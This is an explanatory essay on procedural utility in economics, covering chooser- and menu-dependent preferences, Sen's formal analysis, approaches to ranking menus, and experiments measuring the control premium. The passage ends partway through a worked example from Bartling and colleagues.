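# Procedural utility: how the value of an outcome depends on who chose it

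## What does it mean to care about who chose?

Procedural utility is the value a person gets from how a result comes about, beyond the value of the result itself. It is a term from economics, where most models assume that people care only about what they end up with. A smaller body of research, related to work in psychology, law and philosophy, examines cases in which people also care about how a result came about, and in particular who chose it.

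In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen describes a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. If the host leads the guest to that chair, the guest is delighted. If people seat themselves, the same guest chooses a less comfortable chair.

Economists describe behaviour like this in terms of preferences, utility and outcomes. A preference is a ranking of outcomes, and utility, in its usual modern sense, is a number that is higher for outcomes the person ranks higher. The garden party raises the question of what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is just a seating plan, no single ranking fits the guest's preferences, because the guest ranks the good chair above a plain one when the host decides but reverses that ranking when the guest decides.

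Sen's answer was to describe the outcomes more fully. The seating plan alone is a culmination outcome, the end result without any account of how it came about. A comprehensive outcome includes the process as well: who chose, and from which options. "In the good chair because the host said so" and "in the good chair because I got there first" share a culmination outcome but are different comprehensive outcomes, and a person can like one and dislike the other without contradiction. The guest's ranking of chairs is chooser-dependent, meaning that it changes with who does the choosing. (Whether such a ranking can still obey the usual rules of consistency is a more technical matter, and Sen had a formal treatment of it.)

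Who chooses can also matter when much more is at stake than a chair. *Evolution and Theoretical Implications of the Utility Concept* (2025), a review of what economists have meant by utility, cites three examples from the economist Frank Hahn: taking a job, joining a dangerous military mission and giving part of one's income to charity. A person may do each of these freely or under compulsion. The job, the mission and the donation are the same either way, but most people would rather have chosen them.

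### Why the guest leaves the chair alone

Sen gave four possible explanations of the guest's behaviour, and they differ a good deal in how much they ask of economic theory.

The guest may be thinking of reputation. Someone who grabs the best seat looks greedy and gets fewer invitations. Standard economics already allows for this, because the guest is giving up some comfort now for benefits later and still cares only about end results.

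If choosing affects well-being directly, the utility function has to cover the act of choosing as well as the chair. For example, the guest might feel the stares of the other guests and be unable to enjoy the good chair. This is a modest departure from the standard account, because the guest is still pursuing self-interest.

The guest may also leave the best seat out of moral commitment, thinking it wrong to take it from the others, even if taking it would feel perfectly pleasant. The choice then no longer shows what would make the guest better off, which economists normally want to infer from choices. Convention also weakens the link between choice and welfare, because a guest who follows a rule of good manners may not be weighing reputation, feelings or ethics at all.

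Suppose the guest arrives early, nobody is watching, and nobody will ever learn who took which chair. A guest who now takes the good one was probably worried about reputation or stares. A guest who still leaves it could be acting from commitment, habit or private guilt, and the behaviour alone does not show which.

### Procedural utility

In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, the Zurich economists Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) set out to give such concerns a regular place in economics. They define procedural utility as the well-being people get from the institutional processes they live and act under, to the extent that those processes support a positive sense of self. In one of their examples, university faculty members resent a decision that nobody consulted them about, even when they fully agree with it.

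The definition has three parts. First, utility means well-being, in the broad sense of pleasure and pain, good and bad moods, and satisfaction with life. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, used the word for an object's tendency to produce benefit or pleasure. Later writers used it for the mental state of the person who benefits, and in the twentieth century economists redefined it as a formal ranking inferred from choices. Frey and colleagues return to the mental state, which they are willing to measure by asking people how satisfied they are.

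The second building block is that processes and institutions are sources of well-being regardless of the results they produce. The third explains why. People care about how they see themselves and how others see them, and procedures give them information about both. Frey and colleagues draw on the self-determination theory of psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, which posits three innate needs. Autonomy is feeling that one directs one's own actions, relatedness is feeling connected to others and respected within a group, and competence is feeling capable and effective.

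Because utility here means well-being, a guest at the garden party who would feel bad about grabbing the chair gets procedural utility from leaving it, but a guest who leaves it purely on principle, and is no happier for it, does not. Chooser dependence is therefore the broader concept. It describes how a person ranks things, for whatever reason, and procedural utility is one possible reason.

Frey and colleagues cite a 1993 study by the psychologist Allan Lind and others as evidence that processes matter. It looked at real litigants in court-ordered arbitration, where the court proposed an award and each party could accept it or go to trial. Acceptance depended partly on the size of the award relative to the original demand, as an economist would predict, but much more on whether litigants thought the procedure had been fair. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a litigant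 who trusts the procedure may also trust that the award is about right, and so may accept it because of the result.

Frey and colleagues concede that procedural utility can be counted as one more outcome, so long as "outcome" means anything a person values. Being consulted, for example, would be an outcome for someone who values it. They still use a separate term because economists nearly always use "outcome" in their models to mean income and other instrumental results, and the term draws attention to what those models leave out. They compare it with "transaction costs", the costs of making and enforcing deals, which were always costs like any others but were still useful to name.

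A more serious worry is that one can invent a procedural good to explain any puzzling behaviour after the fact. In *Do Workers Enjoy Procedural Utility?*, Benz and Stutzer (2003) accept that the concept is vulnerable to this, and add that standard economics has the same weakness when it attributes every change in behaviour to some change in relative costs. They argue that researchers need to state in advance when procedural utility should be high or low, and need a measure of utility. That seems the right standard for the concept.

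The idea predates the term "procedural utility". In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill held that a person's own way of arranging their life is best because it is their own, not because it is best in itself. *Contemporary Procedural Utility and Hume's Early Idea of Utility* (2019) traces a very similar idea to David Hume, who, on this reading, used it to justify commerce.

### Where it comes from

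Frey and Stutzer (2004), in *Beyond Outcomes*, sort procedural utility into three sources: institutions, activities and the way people treat one another.

Institutions here are the arrangements by which a society decides who gets what, such as markets, votes, queues and officials. In a 1986 survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, 82% of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels the morning after a snowstorm. A later survey by Frey and Werner Pommerehne asked people to compare ways of dealing with a similar shortage. In it, 73% called the price rise unfair, compared with 57% for allocation by the local authorities and 24% for first come, first served. A lottery was the least popular, and only 14% thought it fair. The questions were hypothetical, however. A higher price also leaves the buyer poorer, so some of the dislike must concern the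 result. Yet respondents in the 1986 study generally accepted price rises when the shop's costs had gone up, which is hard to explain if they minded only the money.

People can like or dislike an activity itself, apart from its result. Someone who enjoys mowing the lawn loses that enjoyment by hiring a gardener, even if the grass ends up the same length. Gambling is the example with the longest history in economic theory. Work may be the most important example. Frey and Stutzer cite the economist Tibor Scitovsky, who suspected that liking or disliking one's job matters more than the differences in satisfaction that come from unequal incomes.

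Treatment by others covers how a boss, an official or a stranger behaves towards a person, including the intentions the person reads into that behaviour. Pay is a good example because it is a number, which makes it easy to hold fixed. Benz and Stutzer used a 1998 survey of British workplaces, with usable answers from 22,622 employees in 1,774 firms. After controlling for earnings and the work people did, they found that workers whose managers regularly asked for their views on pay were more satisfied with it. Firms that consult their staff may be better employers in other ways too, and Benz and Stutzer ran several checks against such explanations.

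Choosing for oneself belongs mainly under activities, which Frey and Stutzer say include a person's attitude to the choice process. The 2003 paper by Frey and colleagues did not include this source, and its definition, which is tied to institutions, would hardly apply to a person alone with a menu. The garden party fits better under treatment, because Frey and Stutzer include the satisfaction of behaving fairly towards other people in that category. The sources overlap in practice. For example, a vote is an institution, something a citizen does, and a sign of how the state regards its citizens.

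### What choosing gets you, and what it is worth anyway

One ordinary reason people want to choose for themselves is that they often know best what they like. The instrumental value of choosing is what a person gains from the better result it brings. Its intrinsic value is what choosing is worth even when it doesn't improve the result.

Suppose a diner picks dishes that bring 7 points of enjoyment on average, while a friend who knows the restaurant would pick dishes worth 10. The instrumental value of ordering is 7 − 10 = −3, so a diner who cared only about food would let the friend order. But if the diner also gets 5 points of pleasure from ordering itself, then ordering brings 7 + 5 = 12 points, compared with 10 from letting the friend do it, so the diner orders.

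An observer would see only that the diner gave up 3 points of food to keep the choice, so the intrinsic value of choosing must be at least 3. To find the exact value, the observer would need to see the diner offered help by better and better friends, until the diner no longer minded who ordered, which would happen with a friend whose dishes were worth 12. The observer would also need to know that the diner knows they order badly. A diner who wrongly expects 11 points from each order will refuse the friend's help even without caring about choice.

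Frey and Stutzer likewise write that people may prefer deciding to delegating even though they expect a worse result on average. An economist who recorded only the dishes would have to conclude that the diner prefers worse food or has no stable preferences. Laboratory evidence suggests that such people are common. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that a large majority of their subjects valued decision rights, meaning the authority to make a particular choice, beyond any instrumental benefit.

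The intrinsic value of choosing can also be negative. Another diner might order meals worth 11 points, compared with 10 for the friend's choices, but dread menus enough to lose 2 points by choosing. Ordering would leave this diner with 9 points, so it is better to let the friend order, even though the meal is slightly worse.

Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, discuss a case similar to Sen's guest, taken from earlier work by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel guilty about leaving the friend with nothing, but she secretly wishes somebody else would give her all of it. In their online experiment, people divided money in some rounds and a computer did so in others. The researchers asked participants what feelings they expected from each option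 and used their choices to work out how much each feeling mattered to them. They then compared how well off participants were with the same division when they had chosen it and when the computer had. Participants were better off when the computer had chosen, and the difference was larger for less equal divisions. Part of the difference may arise because the computer did not reveal the alternative, and merely knowing about a more profitable option also lowered well-being.

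Norma's case makes intrinsic value hard to measure. Bernheim and colleagues write a situation as a pair (X, x), where X is the set of available options and x is the one the person takes. Suppose a utility function U(X, x) explains every choice the person makes. Then U(X, x) + W(X) explains them equally well, whatever W is, because W adds the same amount to every option in a given set and so doesn't affect which one the person chooses. But W may be the part we want to know, which is how good or bad it is for the person to face that set of options.

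The natural remedy of letting people choose whether to choose, as with the diner and the friend, fails for Norma. If she hands the decision to someone who will reliably give her everything, she is still responsible for the result and feels just as guilty. Sen's guest has the same problem, since asking the host for the best chair is hardly more polite than taking it. Bernheim and colleagues count the experiment by Bartling and colleagues among the studies that implicitly assume this problem does not arise. That assumption is more plausible for a diner who enjoys ordering than for someone trying to escape blame, though even the diner exercises some autonomy in deciding to hand over the menu.

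## How can a preference depend on the chooser or the menu and still be consistent?

Economists usually call a person's choices consistent when one fixed ranking of the options could explain all of them. Sen's guest at the garden party fails that test if the options are described only as chairs. In the same 1997 paper, Sen analysed such cases formally. He dropped the assumption that the ranking stays the same whoever chooses and whatever the other options are, but kept the assumption that people maximise, meaning that they choose something they don't rank below any other option. This is weaker than choosing something at least as good as every other option, because a person may have to choose before managing to compare them all.

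### Mangoes and apples

Sen labels each preference with the person who holds it, the person choosing, and the menu, meaning the set of available options. Written on one line, x Pᵢ(j, S) y means that person i strictly prefers x to y when person j, who may also be i, is choosing from menu S. Sen's example is a basket of fruit.

The basket holds one mango, m₁, and two apples, a₁ and a₂, so S = {m₁, a₁, a₂}. Person i likes mangoes better but thinks it rude to take the last one. If j is handing out the fruit, i hopes for the mango. If i has to pick, i takes an apple. Now put a second mango, m₂, in the basket, which makes a larger menu T = {m₁, m₂, a₁, a₂}. Taking a mango no longer leaves the others without one, so i takes it. In symbols:

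- m₁ Pᵢ(j, S) a₁ (one mango, j chooses)
- a₁ Pᵢ(i, S) m₁ (one mango, i chooses)
- m₁ Pᵢ(i, T) a₁ (two mangoes, i chooses)

With one mango in the basket, i's ranking reverses when i chooses instead of j, so it is chooser-dependent. When i chooses, adding a second mango reverses the ranking again, so it is also menu-dependent, meaning that the ranking of two options changes with what other options are available. The menu matters here only when i chooses, since i would want a mango from either basket if j were handing out the fruit.

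In Sen's definition, a preference is menu-independent if the person's ranking of the options on any menu comes from a single ranking of all possible options, with the unavailable ones removed. A shopper with such a preference could list everything from best to worst before leaving home, cross out whatever the shop didn't stock, and buy the highest item remaining. Person i can't write such a list, because i ranks m₁ below a₁ for one basket and above it for the other.

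### The two rules that these choices break

Let C(S) be the set of options that person i would be willing to take from S. The apples are alike, as are the mangoes, so C(S) = {a₁, a₂} and C(T) = {m₁, m₂}.

Property alpha is a rule about shrinking menus. If someone would choose an option from a large menu, they should still be willing to choose it after some of the other options disappear. (The fastest runner in the world is also the fastest runner in their own country.) In symbols, if x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S). Person i breaks it as follows:

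1. i would take m₁ from the larger basket, so m₁ ∈ C(T).
2. m₁ is in the smaller basket too, and the larger basket contains everything in the smaller one, so m₁ ∈ S ⊆ T.
3. By property alpha, m₁ ∈ C(S).
4. But C(S) = {a₁, a₂}, which leaves m₁ out.

The weak axiom of revealed preference, which goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, is a rule about reversals. Someone who takes x and turns down y should not go on to take y on another occasion when x is also there. In symbols, if x ∈ C(S), y ∈ S and y ∉ C(S), then y ∉ C(T) for every menu T that contains x. Put the apple a₁ for x and the mango m₁ for y:

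1. i takes an apple from the smaller basket and turns down the mango, so a₁ ∈ C(S), m₁ ∈ S and m₁ ∉ C(S).
2. The apple is in the larger basket too, so a₁ ∈ T.
3. By the weak axiom, m₁ ∉ C(T).
4. But m₁ ∈ C(T), because i is happy to take either mango when there are two.

The proofs rely on the mangoes being alike. If i were willing to take the new mango, m₂, but still refused the old one, neither rule would be broken, because m₂ was not in the smaller basket.

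Anyone who always picks from the top of a complete, transitive and menu-independent ranking obeys both rules. Economists therefore treat breaking either rule as a sign of irrationality, or at least as evidence that no such ranking exists. Sen accepted that no such ranking exists here but did not accept that i is irrational.

Chooser dependence is harder to detect this way, because both rules compare choices that i makes, and i makes none when j hands out the fruit. An economist could not learn from choices alone that i hoped for the mango, and would have to ask i or watch i's face.

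### Why this is not a framing effect

People also change their minds for bad reasons. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600. Many more people chose one programme when told it would save 200 for certain than when told that 400 would die. This is a framing effect, in which a new description of the same problem changes the choice. Sen held that menu dependence is different because the problem itself has changed. Taking a mango leaves none for anyone else if it is the only one in the basket, but not if there are two.

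This argument seems right for the mango, but a real change of menu is not enough to make a reversal reasonable. Marketing researchers have found that adding a plainly inferior version of a product can draw buyers towards the better version, yet most people would not accept the extra item as a good reason to switch. The mango case differs because i's reason is the others' chance of a mango, which depends on the menu.

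Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, had already argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Two statements can contradict each other, but two acts, such as taking an apple on Monday and a mango on Tuesday, conflict only given some view of what the person was trying to do. These choices conflict if the person wanted the tastiest fruit available, but are consistent if the person wanted the tastiest fruit that good manners allow.

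A theory that lets preferences depend on the menu without restriction can explain any choice. Whatever i takes from a basket, an economist can say that i ranked it first for that basket. The notation therefore predicts nothing by itself, and predictions have to come from the reason the preference depends on the menu. For example, the rule "never take the last of a kind" predicts that even someone who prefers apples will take a mango from a basket with one apple and two mangoes.

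### What a menu reveals, and the value of having options

A ranking can change with the menu for reasons other than manners. In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance you don't know well invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. The acquaintance then offers you either tea or some heroin and cocaine, and you choose home instead. Choosing tea from {tea, home} but home from {tea, home, drugs} breaks property alpha, because you turned home down when it was on the smaller menu. Your choice changed because you learned something about your host from the longer menu.

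R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa told a similar story in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak, then switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs. The diner would never eat either of those, but a restaurant that serves them probably has a good cook.

These stories challenge standard economics less than the mango example does. The diner cares only about the quality of the food and uses the menu as evidence of it. A diner who already knew the restaurant would order steak from either menu. But person i already knows everything about the fruit, and learning more would not make it polite to take the last mango.

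Options can also matter because of what it means to turn them down. In Sen's example, a person who fasts eats no more than a person who is starving, but the one who fasts could eat. Suppose a protester refuses food when a full meal is available, and the chance to eat that meal is part of what gives the fast its value. If the only food is a crust of bread, going hungry would no longer make the point, so the protester eats the crust. The protester goes without food when the menu is {nothing, crust, meal} but not when it is {nothing, crust}, which again violates property alpha.

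### A preference or a self-imposed rule?

So far we have treated i's manners as part of i's preferences, so i ranks the apple above the mango when only one mango is in the basket. Alternatively, we could say that i always prefers mangoes but follows a rule against taking the last one. Sen compared these two ways of modelling the same concern.

In the second version, i first narrows the menu S to a permissible part, K(S), then picks the best option in K(S) by a ranking that doesn't depend on the menu. i's ranking puts mangoes above apples. For the smaller basket, K(S) = {a₁, a₂}, so i takes an apple. The larger basket has no fruit that is the last of its kind, so K(T) = T and i takes a mango.

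The choices are the same in both versions, and Sen showed that this holds in general. For any set of self-imposed constraints and any ordinary ranking, one can build a new ranking for each menu that puts every permissible option above every impermissible one and keeps the permissible options in their ordinary order. A person who maximised the new ranking would choose exactly as the rule-follower does. (This assumes that the rule always permits something. With one mango and one apple in the basket, each fruit is the last of its kind, so i's rule would have to allow an exception or let i go without.) Sen called the new ranking an "as if" preference. He thought the equivalence was mathematically sound but left out something real about why people act as they do.

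The difference matters most for welfare. As with the guest and the chair, we can't tell from i's choices whether i is better off with the apple or has given something up on principle. An economist who reads the "as if" ranking as a measure of i's well-being may therefore conclude that i is better off with the apple when i is worse off.

The rule version also explains i's preference when someone else chooses. A rule about what i may take doesn't apply when j hands out the fruit, so only i's ordinary liking for mangoes matters. One ranking and one rule therefore account for all three of i's preferences, whereas the indexed notation only lists them. This works because the rule in this example is about what i takes. If i thought that nobody should have the last mango, i would also be uncomfortable receiving it from j.

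(Another way to remove the inconsistency is to redescribe the options, so that "the last mango" and "one of two mangoes" are no longer the same thing.)

### Three other ways to value a menu

Other economists have also let menus matter, for different purposes. The main approaches differ in whether a person ranks menus alone or each result together with its menu.

#### Flexibility

David Kreps's 1979 paper *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* concerns someone who picks a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose a person chooses a basket of fruit tonight and will eat one fruit from it tomorrow, when they will be in one of two equally likely moods. In one mood, a mango is worth 10 to them and an apple 4. In the other, a mango is worth 3 and an apple 6.

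A basket with only a mango is worth (10 + 3) / 2 = 6.5 on average. A basket with a mango and an apple is worth (10 + 6) / 2 = 8, because the person can eat whichever suits their mood. The apple adds 1.5 in flexibility, but a second, identical apple would add nothing, and neither would the first if the person were certain to be in the mango mood.

Kreps worked in the other direction, from a ranking of menus to the tastes behind it. He required that adding items never makes a menu worse, and that if adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them to a fuller version of that menu brings none either. Anyone whose complete and transitive ranking of menus meets these conditions behaves as if they had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by the best item it offers for each taste. In this model, options therefore have only instrumental value, which comes from the results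 they may lead to later.

Kreps's analysis leaves out people who would rather have fewer options. Person i might prefer a basket of two apples to one that also contains a mango, to avoid being tempted by the mango. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) extended the analysis to allow a person sometimes to prefer commitment, such as keeping the mango out of the basket. They also enriched the set of things the person ranks, which let them identify the possible future tastes uniquely, as Kreps could not.

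#### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, set aside what people will end up choosing and looked for a ranking of menus by how much freedom they offer. They started from three axioms that look harmless:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them leaves anything to choose.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
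- Adding the same new option to two menus never changes which of them offers more freedom.

Together the axioms imply that one menu offers more freedom than another exactly when it has more options. For example, {m₁} and {a₁} offer equal freedom because each has only one option. If a₂ is added to both, the resulting menus {m₁, a₂} and {a₁, a₂} must also offer equal freedom, so a choice between a mango and an apple offers no more freedom than a choice between two identical apples. Repeating this step, one option at a time, gives the result for menus of any size. Pattanaik and Xu themselves described counting as a "naive" principle, and their theorem is perhaps most useful as a warning about the axioms.

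The third axiom is the weak point. In *Consequentialism and Non-Consequentialism*, Suzumura and Xu (2006) explain the problem for a closely related axiom: a new option may closely resemble something on one menu and nothing on the other. The apple a₂ adds variety to a basket with only a mango, but hardly any to one that already has an apple. Counting also ignores quality, so by this measure three rotten apples offer as much freedom as three good ones. One can defend that as a claim about freedom in the narrow sense, but it makes the count a poor guide to which menu a person would want.

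#### Results together with their menus

Suzumura and Xu's *Characterizations of Consequentialism and Non-consequentialism* (*Journal of Economic Theory*, 2001) ranks pairs (x, A), where (x, A) means getting x by choosing it from menu A. If someone prefers (x, A) to (x, {x}), they value having had the other options even though they end up with the same thing. This comparison comes close to measuring the intrinsic value of choosing, because only the menu varies.

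They described four types of people:

- An extreme consequentialist ignores the menu completely, so (x, A) and (x, B) are always equally good.
- A strong consequentialist looks at the result first and uses the size of the menu only to break ties.
- A strong non-consequentialist looks at the size of the menu first and uses the result only to break ties.
- An extreme non-consequentialist looks only at the size of the menu. Suzumura and Xu compare this type to people who say "Give me liberty, or give me death."

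All four types obey two axioms. The first, a version of Pattanaik and Xu's axiom about adding options, is that adding the same new option to both menus in a comparison never changes which pair of result and menu is better. The second is that choosing x from a menu of two is equally good whatever the other option is. Together they imply that, for a given result, only the number of options matters. Picking a mango from a basket with two apples must be as good as picking it from a basket with two pears, because replacing the apples with pears one at a time never makes picking the mango better or worse.

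Suzumura and Xu also showed in their 2006 paper that, under these axioms, if having one alternative to x is better than having none, a longer menu is always better for someone who gets x. If one alternative is worse than none, a longer menu is always worse, and if one alternative makes no difference, the length of the menu never matters. The axioms therefore rule out someone who likes to choose from five dishes but hates choosing from fifty. The paper also presents a more general framework, in which people can trade a better result against a richer menu.

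Ranking pairs can accommodate the fruit example. Person i can rank (a₁, S) above (m₁, S) and (m₁, T) above (a₁, T), and a complete ranking of all such pairs can still be consistent. But the axiom about adding options rules out this particular ranking. T is S with a second mango, so if the apple is better than the mango from S, it can't be worse than the mango from T. Person i therefore fits none of the four types. Suzumura and Xu noticed the same problem with Sen's example of the invitation to tea.

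### Which of them can represent who chose?

A person might end up with a mango because there was nothing else, or because they picked it from a basket that also held two apples.

| Approach | What the person ranks | The mango alone, compared with the mango from the basket | Can it record who chose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sen | Options, given a chooser and a menu | Left open, because each ranking covers only one menu | Yes |
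| Kreps | Menus, before choosing from them | The basket is better only if the person might come to want an apple | No |
| Pattanaik and Xu | Menus, by the freedom they offer | The basket offers more freedom, by three options to one | No |
| Suzumura and Xu | Pairs of a result and its menu | Equal for an extreme consequentialist; the basket is better for the other three types | No |

A menu doesn't record who chose from it, even if we treat a person who didn't choose as having had a menu of one. Suppose j takes the mango out of the basket and gives it to i. If an economist writes this as (m₁, S), it looks the same as i having picked the mango. If the economist writes (m₁, {m₁}), on the grounds that i had no say, it looks the same as if there had never been any apples. Neither version shows whether the chooser was a friend, a stranger or a machine. The simplest fix is to add the chooser as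 a third item, so that people rank triples (x, A, j).

Even a triple leaves a good deal out. The economist Martin Sandbu's *Valuing Processes* (2007) is about the value people place on processes themselves, which can include more than a menu and a chooser. For example, j might pick the mango after asking i, after tossing a coin, or on somebody's orders. An economist can add any such detail that people care about to the description. But the longer the description, the fewer situations fit it, and the less the economist can infer about one choice from another.

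Sen's indexed rankings also aren't enough for someone deciding whether to delegate. They compare a mango with an apple when i chooses, and again when j chooses, but they don't show whether i would rather have the apple that i politely takes or the mango that j hands over. That requires a comparison between choosers, (a₁, S, i) against (m₁, S, j), which we can't infer from i's picks from the basket. Bernheim and colleagues expressed this difficulty with their unknown term W(X).

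## How do experiments separate the value of choosing from the value of what is chosen?

Experimenters test whether people would rather choose or have someone else choose by letting them either make a choice themselves or hand it to a delegate, a person or device that would choose for them. Economists use the term "control premium" for the money or expected earnings that someone gives up to keep the choice.

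People may keep a choice for themselves only because they expect to choose better than someone else would. That expectation varies from person to person and may be wrong.

Some researchers have measured this expectation and subtracted it. Others have set up situations in which it can't affect the comparison, which is harder but leaves less doubt.

### Betting on yourself or on a partner

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) asked people to bet on a quiz question that either they or a partner would answer. According to the 2012 working-paper version, participants first looked at each question from both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would get it right. They learned about the bets only afterwards. They then chose between a bet on one of their own questions and a bet on one of their partner's, each paying $20 for a correct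 answer and nothing for a wrong one. When choosing, they saw their two earlier estimates but not the questions.

Suppose a participant gave herself a 55% chance on her question and her partner a 60% chance on his. By her own estimates, the bet on herself is worth $11 and the bet on him $12, so she gives up $1 by betting on herself. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because the two bets have the same payoffs and differ only in the chance of winning.

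If participants had wanted only money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, given their beliefs. They actually did so in 64.9%, according to a summary of the published results by Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the 56.4% is calculated from participants' own beliefs, overconfident or not. Random carelessness can't either, because it would pull the share towards 50%.

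The average control premium was 8% to 15% of expected earnings from the bets. In the working paper this came to between $0.62 and $1.19, on bets worth about $8 on average. The range reflects two ways of estimating how much each person would give up. Someone who bets on herself when her chance is 5 points lower than her partner's, but bets on him when it is 15 points lower, switches somewhere in between. The higher estimate assumes each person switches at the midpoint of their interval. The lower one counts people as having no premium unless they gave up expected money at some point. By that stricter rule, 45 of the 69 people whose choices fitted a single cutoff had no premium, 18 had a positive one and 6 a negative one, so the average depends heavily on a minority.

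Another possible explanation is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting on chances one can't judge well. People know more about their own abilities than about a stranger's, so Owens and colleagues gave some participants more information, including the partner's stated confidence, his score on a practice quiz, and how often earlier participants had answered the question correctly. With all this information, the pooled choices showed hardly any premium (0.4 percentage points, compared with 4.4 when participants saw only the question). But the average individual's cutoff rose from about 4 points to nearly 8. A few people who kept betting on their partners account for much of the discrepancy between the two results. Owens and colleagues concluded that the premium is separate from ambiguity aversion, although groups of 26 to 33 people seem small for that conclusion.

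The method may also understate the premium. To encourage honest estimates, the researchers paid participants according to either a bet on the question or a lottery with a known chance of winning, depending on the probability they had stated. A participant who preferred relying on herself to a lottery had a reason to overstate her chances. Her later bets on herself would then look as if she were only trying to win more money.

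In this experiment, however, people kept the chance to earn the money by their own performance, which is not really a choice among options. Someone might enjoy earning money this way and still be happy to let a friend choose their dinner.

### Paying to choose when choosing doesn't help

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues studied something closer to choice in the ordinary sense. Fifty participants in London looked at pairs of coloured shapes and tried to pick the better one. The researchers told them to look for any rules, but there were none, and every participant picked the better shape half the time. In gain rounds, participants won £10 for a correct pick and nothing for a wrong one. In loss rounds, they lost nothing for a correct pick and £10 for a wrong one.

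After 120 rounds of practice, participants could hand each new decision to an "advisor", a computer algorithm with a stated success rate and fee. The researchers valued an advisor with 90% accuracy and a £5 fee at 0.9 × £10 − £5 = £4. Since guessing was worth £5 on average, a participant who cared only about money should have refused this advisor and accepted any worth more than £5. The researchers made half the advisors worth accepting.

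Participants delegated only about 29% of the time. When delegating would have paid, they kept the choice in 47% of gain rounds and 48% of loss rounds. They delegated when they should have chosen in only about 5% of the rounds where that error was possible. On average they were indifferent between choosing and delegating only when the advisor was worth £8.15, which implies a control premium of £3.15. In loss rounds the premium was £4.18.

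The participants were slightly overconfident, estimating at the end that they had picked correctly 57% of the time on average. When the researchers used each person's own estimate instead of the true 50%, the premium fell to £2.50 for gains and £3.53 for losses but remained large.

This correction may not go far enough. It uses each participant's average confidence over the whole session, but participants saw each pair of shapes before deciding whether to delegate. Someone with modest average confidence might have felt sure about a few pairs, and keeping the choice for those pairs would have been sensible given what they believed.

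Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also concluded that participants knew that keeping control was costing them money. Participants estimated how often they had made the right decision about delegating, and the average estimate was close to the truth. People who delegated better also tended to give higher estimates, though for gains this relationship fell just short of statistical significance. But participants could have known that they got about a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing that nearly all the errors were in favor of keeping control. The conclusion is plausible, but asking participants directly about the cost would have provided better evidence.

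### Do people still want to choose when they stand to lose?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that the premium was about as large for losses as for gains, so they saw no sign that people delegate unpleasant choices to avoid regretting them. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*.

In a second experiment, 108 students drew cards worth $1 to $9. On some turns a simulated manager let them pick the deck, and on others a different manager told them which deck to take. The researchers told the students that most people averaged $5, so that anything less would feel like a loss. Students were more satisfied with a payoff when they had picked the deck, but the difference was much smaller for low payoffs than for high ones.

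The students then compared pairs of imaginary job offers in which the manager who allowed choice always paid less. They favoured that manager in 64% of answers when the difference was $1, 36% when it was $2, and 7% when it was $8. For differences of up to $4, they preferred the job with choice 38% of the time when both offers paid more than $5, and 30% of the time when both paid less than that.

The threat of a loss weakened the wish to choose but didn't remove it. The two studies' results may differ because they used different kinds of loss. DeCaro and colleagues' students still earned money, but less than their peers, while the London participants lost £10 from their score. The cost of choosing was also much easier to see in the job offers than in an advisor's accuracy and fee, and people may be quicker to give up a choice when they can easily see what it costs.

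One advantage of the job offers is that each fixed the pay in advance, so students couldn't earn more by taking the job that let them choose. But the offers were imaginary, and the manager who allowed no choice was also rude (one of the instructions was "Always do as I say"). Some students may therefore have accepted lower pay to avoid an unpleasant boss.

### Comparing the same two lotteries inside and outside a game

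In their 2014 study, Bartling and colleagues accounted for expectations without asking about them. They found two lotteries that a person treated as equally good when only one came with a decision right, then asked the person to value both lotteries without the right. Any difference between the two values must come from the right itself.

The experiment began with a game in which a principal and an agent shared a project. Whoever held the decision right picked one of two versions of the project and chose an effort level up to 100, which was the percentage chance of success. Only that player paid for the effort. The principal did a little better under one version and the agent under the other.

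The principal starts with the right to decide and names the lowest effort from the agent for which she would give it up. The agent has privately committed to an effort level. If it meets her minimum, he gets the right. Otherwise, she keeps it and carries out her own plan.

This minimum works like the lowest price a seller will accept. If the principal sets it too high, she may keep the right when she would have preferred to delegate. If she sets it too low, she may have to delegate when she would rather not. Her best strategy is to name the effort at which she is indifferent between keeping the right and delegating it, whatever she expects the agent to do.

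The numbers from one of the ten games show how this works. The principal gets 220 points if her preferred version succeeds, 190 if the agent's does, and 100 if the project fails. An effort of E costs 0.01 × E² points. Take a principal who cares only about her average earnings:

1. If she keeps the right, her best effort is 60, which costs 36 points. She ends up with 184 points with a 60% chance and 64 points with a 40% chance, or 136 on average.
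2. If she delegates and the agent chooses effort e, she gets 190 points with an e% chance and 100 otherwise, and pays nothing. Her average is 100 + 0.9e.
3. These averages are equal when e = 40, so she should accept any effort of at least 40.
4. Suppose she insists on 65. At that level delegation would give her 158.5 points on average.
5. She therefore treats 136 points with the right as equal to 158.5 points without it. To her, the right is worth 22.5 points, or about 17% of what she earns by keeping it.

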